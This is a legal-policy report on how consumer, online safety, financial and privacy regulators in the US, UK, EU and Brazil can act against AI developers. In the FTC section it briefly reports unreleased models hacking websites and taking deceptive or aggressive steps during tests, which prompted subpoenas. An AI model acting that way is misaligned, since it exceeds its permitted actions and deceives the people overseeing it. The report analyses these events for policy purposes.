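| A media conglomerate, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works | They sold "Active Listening" advertising that supposedly used conversations captured by people's devices, but they were reselling email lists | $880,000 from the conglomerate and $25,000 from each of the others |
| FBA Machine | It falsely guaranteed income from online shops run with AI software | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
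| Air AI | It misled small businesses about earnings, refunds and the performance of its products | $18 million judgment, of which the operators pay $50,000 |
| accessiBe | It misrepresented its AI tool's ability to make websites meet accessibility guidelines | $1 million |
| Workado | It said it had built its detector of AI-written text on a broad range of material, when the training was mainly on academic text | None; the order prohibits unsupported claims |

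The FTC collects less than the full amount of its largest judgments because it suspends part of the sum when a defendant cannot pay. The "Active Listening" case shows that deception law has little to do with how powerful a product is. The FTC complained, among other things, that the software did not listen to people's conversations. If it had listened, with their consent and an accurate description, there would have been no deception. Similarly, a developer that truthfully advertised a model as excellent at designing toxins would have made no false claim.

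### The proposed statement on suppressed accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed to apply deception law to the way developers shape their models' answers. Under its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company could violate Section 5 by misrepresenting how likely wrong answers are, or by secretly designing its system to pursue objectives that users would not expect. A wrong answer would not in itself be a violation. The FTC reasons that AI companies have told consumers, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. A developer that secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal would therefore mislead its customers. It could avoid this by disclosing the goal prominently.

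The proposal came out of a December 2025 executive order directed at state AI laws, and FTC officials presented it as a response to the "subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The two commissioners approved it for publication on 1 July, and the comment period closed on 31 July. The FTC had not published a final version by early December 2026. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC reads Section 5 and would not bind a court.

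Sayyed, whose comment the think tank TechFreedom published, agrees that AI companies have no exemption from Section 5 and that hidden objectives can be deceptive. He objects mainly to the implied promise. The FTC derives a single claim for the whole industry from several companies' slogans, many of which he considers puffery, and offers no survey showing that consumers interpret them the same way. It does cite a figure that users accept AI answers unchecked more than 90 per cent of the time. Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on the answers, but it does not show what they expect about training. They might well expect a system that balances accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

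He also finds the proposal selective because a footnote exempts certain refusals to produce content and limits imposed for cybersecurity, even though an undisclosed safety refusal frustrates the user's objective just as an undisclosed political preference does. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) go further. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, they want the FTC to withdraw the proposal because the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

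Sayyed's argument about evidence is stronger. But if the FTC could infer a promise from the general tone of an industry's advertising, its mandate would extend well beyond ideology. It could also infer a promise that developers have checked their products for serious dangers, and then act against a developer that never mentioned safety. The commissioners have not proposed this, and they would need proof of what consumers expect, which they also lack for ideology.

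### The FTC's demands for information

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the FTC require companies to answer questions for a study without first suspecting them of breaking the law. On 11 September 2025, AP News (2025) reported an FTC inquiry into companion chatbots and their effects on children. The agency used this power to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It wanted to know, among other things, how the companies tested their chatbots for harm to children and what they told parents.

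A second investigation is closer to frontier risk. It followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or took deceptive or aggressive steps during tests. The FTC disclosed it on 30 September 2026, one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October the agency sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the demands concern potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

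Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, according to a person familiar with the investigation cited in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). The FTC wants marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. It plans to compel senior executives to answer questions and to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

The request for marketing materials fits the FTC's mandate. Nobody has bought an unreleased model because of a false claim, and hacking a website is not in itself deception. But if a company was telling customers that its safeguards worked while its own records showed otherwise, the FTC could use the contradiction to build a deception case. It could also allege unfairness, but would have to show substantial injury to consumers, such as people whose data was on the hacked sites. Curi reports that Ferguson agrees that companies should not release unsafe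 AI systems, but Section 5 gives him no power to require a licence before release.

On the day the demands went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The same laws are harder to apply to a company's promises about how it will develop its next model than to claims about a product people already use.

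### When a developer breaks its own safety policy

Suppose a developer publishes a policy on its website saying it will not release a model that could help make biological weapons until outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards work. A competitor then announces a new model, and the developer releases its own without the outside tests but leaves the policy on its website.

The FTC would begin with the wording. A commitment to outside testing before release is specific, and anyone with the records can check whether the testing happened. "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" is puffery, and "we aim to test our models thoroughly" is not much better. Sayyed writes that liability attaches to "the mismatch between representations and reality" and not to the underlying design choice. If the developer had quietly deleted the commitment a week before the release, its policy would have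 matched its conduct on the day, and the case would be much weaker, though a customer who bought an annual subscription while the old policy was in force might still have a grievance.

The FTC needs to show only that a statement in the policy was likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point. Those consumers can be businesses, like the small firms that bought from Air AI. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone relied on the statement, whereas a person suing privately for fraud must generally show that they believed it and acted on it. Still, a hospital that chose this developer because of its testing policy would be a far better witness than a casual user who has never read the policy.

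The developer would probably contest materiality. It could say that it wrote the policy for governments and researchers, and that customers choose a chatbot for its price and quality. Mufarrige (2026), head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, gives this some support in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*. He argues that car buyers need to know the full price but not how the engine works, and that privacy is often a secondary characteristic, so claims about it may be less likely to be material. A developer could say the same of tests for biological weapons. However, the FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it treats safety as one of the central subjects. The presumption seems more appropriate when the developer has used its policy to win customers, for instance in a sales presentation, than when the policy appears in a technical appendix.

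The FTC has long treated privacy policies as promises to customers, and it charged Wyndham with both deception over its privacy policy and unfair security practices. A specific safety policy that a developer uses in its marketing and then violates looks similar enough for a case to succeed. The remedy would be weaker, because the FTC can rarely fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and a developer could comply with an order against misrepresentation either by carrying out the tests it promised or by no longer promising them.

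A developer that promises nothing has made no statement for the FTC to compare with its conduct. Silence can still deceive if it leaves a reasonable expectation uncorrected, but the FTC has been cautious about this since its 1984 decision on International Harvester. The company knew for years that the fuel caps on its tractors could release a jet of burning petrol, but it did not properly warn its customers. Several people were burned, one fatally. The commissioners held that the silence was not deceptive, because the company had said nothing misleading about the caps, but they did find it unfair.

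Unfairness is therefore the better route against a silent developer, but it requires more proof. The FTC would have to show that the release was likely to cause substantial injury and that the model's benefits did not outweigh it. In International Harvester, the FTC could point to farmers who had been burned. If a model has not yet helped anyone build a weapon, the FTC would have to establish the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The victims of an attack would also mostly be bystanders, but that may be less of an obstacle, since in Rytr the FTC wanted to protect readers of reviews, not Rytr's own subscribers.

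Deception law gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise developers to publish vague policies or none. Legislators can rule out publishing nothing by making publication compulsory. New York's RAISE Act, for example, imposes safety and disclosure requirements on large AI developers, as Alston & Bird note. A company that must describe its safety practices can no longer avoid false statements by staying silent, but it can still describe weak practices truthfully.

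### Italy's consumer case against DeepSeek

European consumer law is stricter about omissions. Like Section 5, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading statements. It also treats leaving out material information as misleading if an average consumer needs it to make an informed decision and would probably have decided differently with it. In Italy, the competition authority (AGCM) enforces these rules. It is separate from the privacy authority, the Garante.

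In June 2025 the AGCM opened a case against DeepSeek over concerns that it did not warn users clearly and immediately enough about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that language models sometimes produce. DeepSeek had disputed the Garante's jurisdiction, but it negotiated with the AGCM and offered to make its warnings clearer and more prominent and to work on reducing hallucinations. The AGCM made these commitments binding and announced in January 2026 that it had closed the case without fining DeepSeek or finding that it had broken the law.

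An inadequate warning was enough for the AGCM to open the case, without a false advertisement or personal data. The AGCM accepted that no developer can yet eliminate hallucinations, so the case was mainly about whether users knew that an answer might be false. Knowing this helps a student who might otherwise copy an invented quotation into an essay, but it doesn't protect people whom a user harms with a correct answer.

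The directive also has a rule on broken promises that Section 5 lacks. A trader misleads consumers if it says it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in that code, in a way that would probably affect an average consumer's decision. A safety code that several AI developers have signed could qualify. A policy that one developer wrote for itself is less likely to qualify, because the directive defines a code as rules for traders who undertake to be bound by it. The AGCM might have to treat such a policy as an ordinary misleading statement instead.

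## Types of service and sector as the basis for acting

Privacy and consumer law apply to almost any business that handles personal data or sells to the public. Many other statutes apply only to listed kinds of service, firm or object, such as search engines, financial advisers or toys. Under these statutes, regulators have to decide which category a product belongs to before they can consider whether it did any harm. A chatbot may fit several categories or none, and its developer can change how it is classified by adding or removing a feature.

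The UK relies heavily on laws of this kind. *X marks the spot*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, contrasts the UK with the EU and its AI Act. British governments instead took what they called a "pro-innovation" approach and left AI to existing regulators. Ofcom deals with online safety, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) with privacy and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) with the conduct of financial firms. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models but does not regulate them. Ministers have defended the arrangement as agile, while critics have called it a patchwork with gaps, one of which Grok exposed in January 2026.

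### Grok and the Online Safety Act

Elon Musk's company xAI offers its chatbot Grok through an account on the social network X, which users can ask to alter photographs, and as a standalone service, where a person talks to the chatbot one-on-one. Around the start of 2026, users were getting Grok to undress real women and children in photographs, and the images spread across X.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator was examining whether X had properly assessed the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, and whether it had met its duties to protect users from them. The Online Safety Act 2023 imposes these duties on X because X is a user-to-user service, meaning one where people can share content with each other.

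The standalone service was a different matter. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot escapes the Act altogether if it meets three conditions:

1. People can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users. If they can share content, it is a user-to-user service.
2. It does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers. If it does, it is a search service.
3. It cannot generate pornographic content. If it can, the provider must use highly effective age checks to keep children away from that content.

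Grok did not meet the third condition, since xAI's terms allowed it to generate pornography. The Act therefore applied to the standalone service, but Ofcom said it could not investigate the illegal images made there. The Act has a second test, which concerns content. Its duties on illegal content cover only what users share with each other and what they find in or through search results. An image that Grok makes for one person without searching the web is not covered unless that person shares it, for example by posting it on X. The only remaining rule requires age checks for pornography, so Ofcom could investigate whether xAI was keeping children from seeing pornography, but not whether its service was producing illegal sexual images of children.

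On the same day, the ICO announced its own investigation, which covers xAI as well as X. It is looking at how the companies developed and deployed Grok, whether they processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. Macfarlanes consider this the more straightforward route. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and Ofcom up to £18 million or 10 per cent.

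So the ICO, the privacy regulator, could pursue the developer over the images, but Ofcom, which Parliament had made responsible for dealing with online harm, could not. The ICO's power depended on the victims being real. A sexual image of an invented child is also illegal in the UK, but it need not contain anyone's personal data, and the ICO would then need another basis for acting, for instance the photographs used for training. Criminal law has fewer such gaps. Since 6 February it has been an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, but police and prosecutors enforce that law, and it gives Ofcom no new power over chatbots.

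Nobody doubted Ofcom's legal competence to investigate X, but that half of the case was still open after nine months. On 14 October Ofcom announced that it had moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law. It had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. X had since changed its systems, so Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and to how X handles reports and complaints. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok was still generating sexualised images on request, even when users stated that the people in them had not consented. Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and hear X's response before it can impose a fine.

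### The promise to close the gap

On 16 February the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to "shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content (DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026)). Eight in 10 UK children and two-thirds of adults use AI chatbots, and both groups use them for companionship (Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026)), a kind of private conversation the Act mostly leaves out.

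Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, argues that Parliament built the whole Act around limiting the spread of content, so adding chatbots to the list of regulated services might achieve little. The Act requires user-to-user services to assess how easily, quickly and widely content may spread through them. This makes sense for a social network, but a chatbot can encourage someone to commit suicide without spreading any content. The Act also tells services to consider their algorithms. It uses that word 22 times without defining it, and in context the word seems to mean the systems that choose which posts people see.

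Ofcom has tried to stretch the existing wording. It said in a 2024 letter that when users can build chatbots and offer them to others, as on Character.AI, everything those chatbots write is user-generated content. Rei-Anderson doubts this, because the Act requires that another user may encounter the content, and nobody else encounters a private conversation. He also finds it unclear whether a search that a chatbot runs on a user's behalf produces search results under the Act, which defines them as content presented in response to a user's search request.

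Parliament responded with the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which received Royal Assent on 29 April. It adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act, which lets a minister amend that Act by regulations, but it places no duty on chatbot providers. The minister may use this power to reduce two risks to people in the UK: illegal AI-generated content, and the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", which include terrorism and child sexual abuse. An AI service is any internet service that can generate such content, even if that is a small part of what it does, so the three conditions would no longer protect a standalone chatbot.

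The power partly answers Rei-Anderson's objection, which he published before the final text. Ministers can copy the existing duties across, but they can also write similar ones about the design and operation of AI services, so they could require a developer to prevent its model from producing illegal images. They can also cover providers abroad and exempt particular kinds of service. The exemptions matter because he also worried that a site hosting thousands of downloadable models could hardly assess each one.

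The minister may not, however, change the section that defines harm, which the Online Safety Act confines to physical and psychological harm. The power also does not cover answers that are harmful but lawful, unless somebody uses the service for one of the listed offences. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* objected to using such wide-ranging powers for this purpose. It is unusual to let a minister rewrite a major statute by regulations, even though both Houses must approve them. The argument for doing so is speed, but progress so far has been poor. The Act requires a progress report by 31 December 2026 unless ministers have laid draft regulations by then, and they appear to have laid none by early December. Ofcom's remit over standalone chatbots had not changed in the ten months since the promise in February.

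### Why ChatGPT is a search engine in the EU

The European Commission, the EU's executive, faced a similar problem in fitting ChatGPT into existing legal categories. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 places its heaviest duties on "very large" online platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT had a reported 159 million. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot to receive either designation.

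OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). It must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, including the spread of illegal content and negative effects on minors, mental health, elections and public security. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* adds that OpenAI must undergo independent audits and give regulators and approved researchers access to its data. The Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

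It is less certain how much of ChatGPT this covers. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and that returns results in any format. ChatGPT does this when it looks something up online and summarises what it finds, but not when it answers from what it learned in training. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of a local election. The DSA should apply to the answer when a user asks who the candidates are, but it may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for, although misinformation could do more damage there.

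The distinction between answers that use search and answers that don't is hard to apply in practice, because ChatGPT often determines automatically whether to search. Two people who ask the same question could therefore get different kinds of answer. The Commission could argue that one service produces both kinds and that OpenAI must assess the risks of the whole service. The announcement refers to risks stemming from the "service and algorithmic systems", which supports this reading. OpenAI could reply that the Commission's power covers a search engine and not conversations without a search. Nobody had tested either argument in court by early December.

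The other available label was "online platform", the DSA's category for social networks and marketplaces. It fits ChatGPT badly because such a platform stores information and spreads it to the public at a user's request, whereas a chatbot's answer normally goes to one person. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

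Stan gives another reason not to call ChatGPT a platform. Under the safe harbour on which platform law rests, a company is not liable for illegal material that its users upload, as long as it does not know about the material or removes it once it does. The label would suggest that ChatGPT's answers are someone else's content. Stan perhaps overstates what OpenAI would have gained, since the DSA's exemption depends on who provided the information, not on the label, and a court could well find that OpenAI's model composed the answer. But the label would have given OpenAI an argument in every later lawsuit over a defamatory or dangerous answer.

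The threshold is based on the number of users, regardless of what a model can do. A developer that offers a far more capable model to a few thousand selected customers stays below it, and the designation would not have covered ChatGPT when it was new and small. In BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026), Lena-Maria Boswald of the think tank Interface notes that OpenAI already has risk-management duties under the AI Act and that the DSA could widen them. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties that would apply when a service fits no category.

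### Financial advice from outside the perimeter

Sector supervisors determine which firms they regulate by activity. In the UK, a firm needs the FCA's authorisation if it carries on a specified activity, in relation to a specified financial product, by way of business. Supervisors call the boundary around these activities the perimeter. The Treasury sets it, and the FCA can only recommend changes.

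Suppose a woman of 58 tells a chatbot her salary, savings and health and asks what to do with her pension. The chatbot recommends moving it into a particular fund. A human adviser who made this kind of personal recommendation for a living would need authorisation, and the woman could seek redress through formal channels if the advice was bad. General information about pensions counts as guidance and needs no authorisation.

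In July 2026 the FCA published *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a review of AI in consumer finance by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. It found that about 26 per cent of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that few realise they would have no formal route to compensation. *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these tools as entirely outside the regulatory perimeter, but Mills is more careful. The perimeter applies whatever technology a firm uses, and Mills is concerned that these tools shape decisions "without clearly undertaking regulated activities". A developer whose chatbot recommends a particular fund to a particular person may be carrying on a regulated activity, or close to doing so. The Treasury wrote the tests with separate roles such as adviser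 and broker in mind, and they do not give a clear answer.

The review expects the strain to grow as people hand over more of the work. It sets out five stages:

| Role of the person | What the AI does | How the perimeter copes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Works well |
| Collaborator | Helps to compare and rank options | AI starts to influence choices from outside |
| Consultant | Makes personal recommendations | Advice may resemble a regulated activity without being one |
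| Approver | Prepares transactions for the person to authorise | Equivalent services may operate without oversight |
| Observer | Acts continuously within set limits | May miss the companies with the most influence |

The way a developer earns money could add to this strain. A developer that sells subscriptions earns the same whichever fund the woman picks. If it starts taking referral fees or paid placements, it has a reason to prefer one fund to another, as a broker does. Mills warns that such arrangements could become established before oversight catches up, though he had not seen technology firms trying to make financial services a core business.

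Regulated firms complain that the present arrangement is unfair to them. The FCA now lets them offer "targeted support", which means recommendations designed for a group of customers with common characteristics, but they must follow the full rules to tailor advice to one person. A general-purpose chatbot can tailor its answer to everything the user has typed. One response would be to bring the chatbot inside the regulatory perimeter. The main argument against this is that only about 9 per cent of consumers get traditional advice. If authorisation led developers to block questions about pensions, many people would go back to having no help, and some of the help they had been getting was probably good. Mills sees the same possibility and suggests that the FCA might eventually loosen the rules for regulated firms as well.

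The Mills Review's first recommendation is to "secure and adapt" the regulatory perimeter. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA will review the perimeter within three to six months, which means by early January 2027. If the FCA concludes that developers belong inside the perimeter, it will still have to persuade the Treasury.

### Reaching the developer through its customers

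A supervisor with no power over a developer may still have power over the developer's customers. If a bank builds its chatbot on another company's model, the bank remains responsible to the FCA for what the chatbot does. Under the Senior Managers Regime, named executives must also take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area. An executive responsible for a model will want terms such as access to test results, warning before the model changes, prompt reports of incidents and a way to end the arrangement. The bank can write these into its contract with the developer, so the FCA's rules can indirectly bind a developer it does not supervise.

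How well this works depends on the bank's bargaining power. A large bank may get the terms it wants, but a small lender will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. Only the bank can enforce the contract, and it may be reluctant to do so against a supplier it cannot easily replace. The contract, like an order to the bank itself, does not cover the model's other uses.

Contracts are weaker still against a failure that affects many firms together. Mills describes how an outage, a security breach or a decline in quality at one model provider could affect every firm that relies on it, and how lenders that use similar models might all withdraw from the same group of customers. Even if each bank had sound contracts and a sensible contingency plan, the plans could fail together if every bank meant to switch to the same alternative. Regulators might not see the concentration until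 a failure occurred. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) conclude in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that supervision cannot remain firm by firm.

The UK has a more direct tool, the critical third party regime. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority then oversee the services it provides to the financial sector. The regime covers suppliers of any technology, so an AI developer could qualify just as a cloud company could. It is the only route here that gives a financial regulator direct power over a company that is not a financial firm.

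That power is about resilience. Supervisors could ask whether the model would survive a cyberattack, or how quickly the developer could restore it. A model that gave accurate instructions for making a nerve agent would still do well on such tests if it never went offline. The regime could even work against safety in one respect, because a supervisor responsible for continuity has reason to resist the sudden withdrawal of a model that hundreds of firms depend on, whatever another authority has discovered about it. The regime also does not cover a developer whose model no bank uses, however capable the model is.

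### Products that people can touch

Product safety law could help with dangerous AI because it lets authorities act on a hazard before anyone is injured. The UK modernised this law in the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which gives ministers wide powers to make safety rules for products, defined as tangible items. A talking teddy bear with a language model inside is a product under the Act, and safety rules could take account of how the software makes the bear behave. The same model on a website is not a product, even if it says the same things to a child.

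Parliament could have defined a product to include more than tangible items. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 does so by including software, for anything placed on the market from 9 December 2026. That directive is about compensating people after an injury and gives no authority the power to order a recall, so it does not fill the same gap.

### One answer in six designs

The example of the woman with the pension can show how much depends on a product's design. Suppose now that the fund the chatbot recommended is a fraud. In each case below, the chatbot's answer stays the same and only the product around the model changes. The first five cases are set in the UK.

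| Design | Category | What a regulator can do about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone chatbot with no web search and no pornography | None in the Online Safety Act | Ofcom can do nothing, and the FCA's power over the developer is unclear |
| The same chatbot with web search | Search service | Ofcom can examine how the service handles the fraudster's website, but perhaps not the chatbot's own advice |
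| Users can share answers with each other | User-to-user service | Ofcom can examine the answer once other users can see it, if it amounts to illegal content |
| A pension company puts the chatbot on its website | Authorised financial firm | The FCA can act against the company, but not directly against the developer |
| A manufacturer builds it into a smart speaker | Tangible product | Product safety authorities can deal with a battery that overheats, but hardly with bad advice |
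| ChatGPT with web search in the EU | Very large online search engine | The Commission can examine how the search function spreads fraud in general, but less clearly one conversation |

Privacy law applies to every design that processes what the woman typed about her health and savings. Consumer law also applies if the developer misled her about how reliable the chatbot was, but neither law gives her the protections that a regulated adviser's client would have.

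Regulations under section 216A could bring the first design within Ofcom's remit, but only because the fund is a fraud and fraud is among the priority offences. If the fund were lawful but had high charges and did not suit a woman of 58, she might still lose a good part of her pension, and Ofcom would have no power in any of the six cases. The FCA would have power in one, where the pension company had given the advice under its own name.

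Some of these distinctions make sense. An answer that thousands of people can see may do more harm than one that a single person sees, and a pension company that offers advice invites more trust than a general-purpose chatbot. Others give developers odd incentives. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation by Ofcom could remove web search from its chatbot. The model would still recommend funds, but users would find it harder to check its recommendations against a source.

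## Privacy authorities as coordinators of AI oversight

A legislature that expects new products to fall outside every existing category can give one regulator residual authority, the power to act on AI matters that no other regulator's mandate covers. Brazil's Congress is considering giving this power to the country's privacy authority, the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), and also making it the coordinator of AI oversight.

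A coordinator brings regulators together, gets them to use the same forms and passes each case to whichever regulator has competence. It cannot fine a company or withdraw a product unless a statute also gives it powers of its own. The Dutch privacy authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms since 2023, for example by warning other regulators about risks, but the role gave it no new power to impose penalties. This limit would matter if an AI companion persuaded lonely people to stop seeing their friends, without misusing their data or lying about what it is. If no other regulator has competence, a coordinator can only report the gap, whereas a residual regulator, which covers what the others do not, can open a case.

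### The Meta order

On 26 June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy in Brazil so that it could train generative AI on public posts from its social networks. On 2 July the ANPD ordered it to stop, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about US$9,000) for each day of non-compliance. The ANPD's preliminary view was that legitimate interest did not justify the training, especially where posts revealed sensitive information. It also thought Meta had told users too little, made it needlessly hard to object, and lacked proper safeguards for children's data. The Garante had raised much the same concerns about ChatGPT.

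The order was a preventive measure, so the ANPD could issue it before finishing an investigation. Meta switched off its generative AI features in Brazil two weeks later. On 30 August the ANPD let the training resume under a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and, for the time being, exclude data from the accounts of under-18s.

In September 2025 the government converted the ANPD into a regulatory agency, like Brazil's telecoms and health regulators. This brought its status closer to that of the bodies it might one day coordinate, but gave it no power over AI as such. A law enacted the same month gave the ANPD a second field of work, protecting children online.

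### A national system with the ANPD at its centre

Bill 2338/2023 would be Brazil's general law on AI. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) recount in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* that senators dropped the plan for a single central authority in mid-2024, partly because businesses feared a powerful new state agency. They replaced it with a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA, its Portuguese initials). Under this system, the central bank and the telecoms, health and aviation regulators would supervise AI in their own sectors, and the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, would coordinate them.

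Some senators objected to giving the ANPD residual authority too. They proposed one amendment to delete it and two others on the grounds that the draft granted it in two places and concentrated too much power in one body. Gomes, the senator in charge of the bill, replied in his report, *Complementação de Voto*, that the provision filled a gap and did not overlap with anyone's powers. He clarified the wording but kept the substance. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*.

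A second bill, which the government sent to Congress in December 2025, sets out the ANPD's role in more detail. *Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025) reproduces the text. As coordinator, the ANPD could issue binding general rules on how companies disclose their use of AI, assess its impact and report serious incidents. It could sign agreements with sector regulators about who does what, investigate jointly with them, and accredit outside institutions to examine data for audits. It would have to consult the other regulators before issuing general rules, but their advice would not bind it. Each sector regulator would then write specific rules for its own field.

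As "residual regulator", the ANPD would have full power to make rules, inspect and punish in any economic or social activity that has no sector regulator. This would probably include the AI companion, as well as the training of general-purpose models, which no sector regulator in Brazil supervises.

The ANPD's residual role is narrower than it looks, because it depends on the activity and not on the risk. If a bank puts a chatbot on its website, the activity is banking and the central bank is responsible. If the chatbot explains how to make a toxin, the central bank has no relevant expertise and perhaps no power to act, because the bill lets sector regulators act only within their existing fields. The ANPD could pursue the developer over the model but might have no authority over the bank's chatbot. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Brazil* describes the residual role more broadly, as covering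 AI matters "not clearly allocated to another authority". Congress could remove the doubt by putting similar wording in the law.

The government's bill also places a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence above the ANPD. Its members would be the head of the ANPD and the heads of up to five ministries. The council would approve the strategic guidelines that the ANPD and the sector regulators have to implement. It could also require them to consider whether the list of high-risk uses needs updating, but it could not decide individual cases.

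### Who may propose the ANPD's new tasks

The government needed a second bill because Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws that create federal bodies. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may pass a law that costs the government money, provided the law does not reorganise public bodies or assign tasks to them. Bill 2338 came from a senator, and it assigns tasks to the ANPD. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* warns that the Senate's text may therefore contain a *vício de iniciativa*, a defect in who initiated it. The president cannot cure such a defect by signing the bill.

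In August 2018 President Michel Temer vetoed the articles of the data protection law that would have created the ANPD, on the ground that this rule barred Congress from proposing them. He created the agency himself four months later. The Supreme Court's test also covers new tasks for an existing body, so the fact that the ANPD already exists probably doesn't make the present case easier. If Congress ignored the problem, a developer that the ANPD fined under the new law could ask a court to annul the fine for lack of legal authority.

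The president proposed the second bill, number 6237/2025, so it does not have this defect. But the two bills depend on each other. Bill 2338 contains most of the duties for companies, and the government's bill contains the provisions on the regulator. If Congress passed only Bill 2338, the regulator's authority to enforce those duties would be in doubt. The regulator would have little to enforce if Congress passed only the government's bill.

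Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, had agreed to a vote on 27 May. The vote did not take place that day, and on 9 June Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber was still drafting its text and that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 5 November, Caldero (2026) reported in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* that Bill 2338 was still in the Chamber. If the deputies change the text, it has to go back to the Senate. Barbieri Advogados expected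 the law to be delayed until 2027 if it did not pass before the elections, and that delay now seems likely.

### Duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk

The Senate's text applies its heavier duties on general-purpose AI only to systems that carry systemic risk. Before putting such a system on the market, a developer must describe the model, document the tests it ran to find and manage foreseeable risks, and record the risks it could not remove. It must also provide technical documentation and clear instructions so that companies building on the system understand how it works. Four amendments would have limited the duties to high-risk systems. Gomes rejected them because the text already limited the duties to systems with systemic risk.

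Almost all of these requirements concern documentation. A developer that documented a serious remaining risk would have met that duty, and the regulator would need another provision to stop the release. Zanatta and Rielli note that in the final days senators removed a stronger duty that would have required developers of generative AI to take measures to mitigate foreseeable risks before selling it.

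The bill defines systemic risk as the potential for significant adverse effects on individual and social fundamental rights. A biological attack would violate many people's right to life, so the ANPD could argue that a model able to assist one poses a systemic risk. But the definition has no threshold of capability or computing power, so the ANPD would have to develop one. The government's bill would also let the ANPD and sector regulators designate general-purpose models on the market as having "material relevance", but does not specify what follows from the designation.

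The most important limit is that Bill 2338 does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, as long as the developer respects consumer, environmental and data protection law. The government's bill gives the ANPD residual authority over the "development" of models, but the ANPD would have almost no AI duties to enforce while a model stays inside the company. It could ask about the personal data in the training set, as it already can.

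A rival proposal, Bill 762/2026, would go further by requiring high-impact systems to be certified before they operate in Brazil. The ANPD would set the technical requirements and issue the certificates (Demarest, *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives*, 2026). This would turn a privacy authority into something close to a licensing body.

### What the ANPD can do until a law passes

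For now the ANPD acts under the data protection law, which lets it suspend data processing, as it did with Meta, and fine a company up to 2 per cent of its revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per infringement. The children's law also gives it some power over digital services that minors are likely to use. The ANPD has no general power over a model's capabilities.

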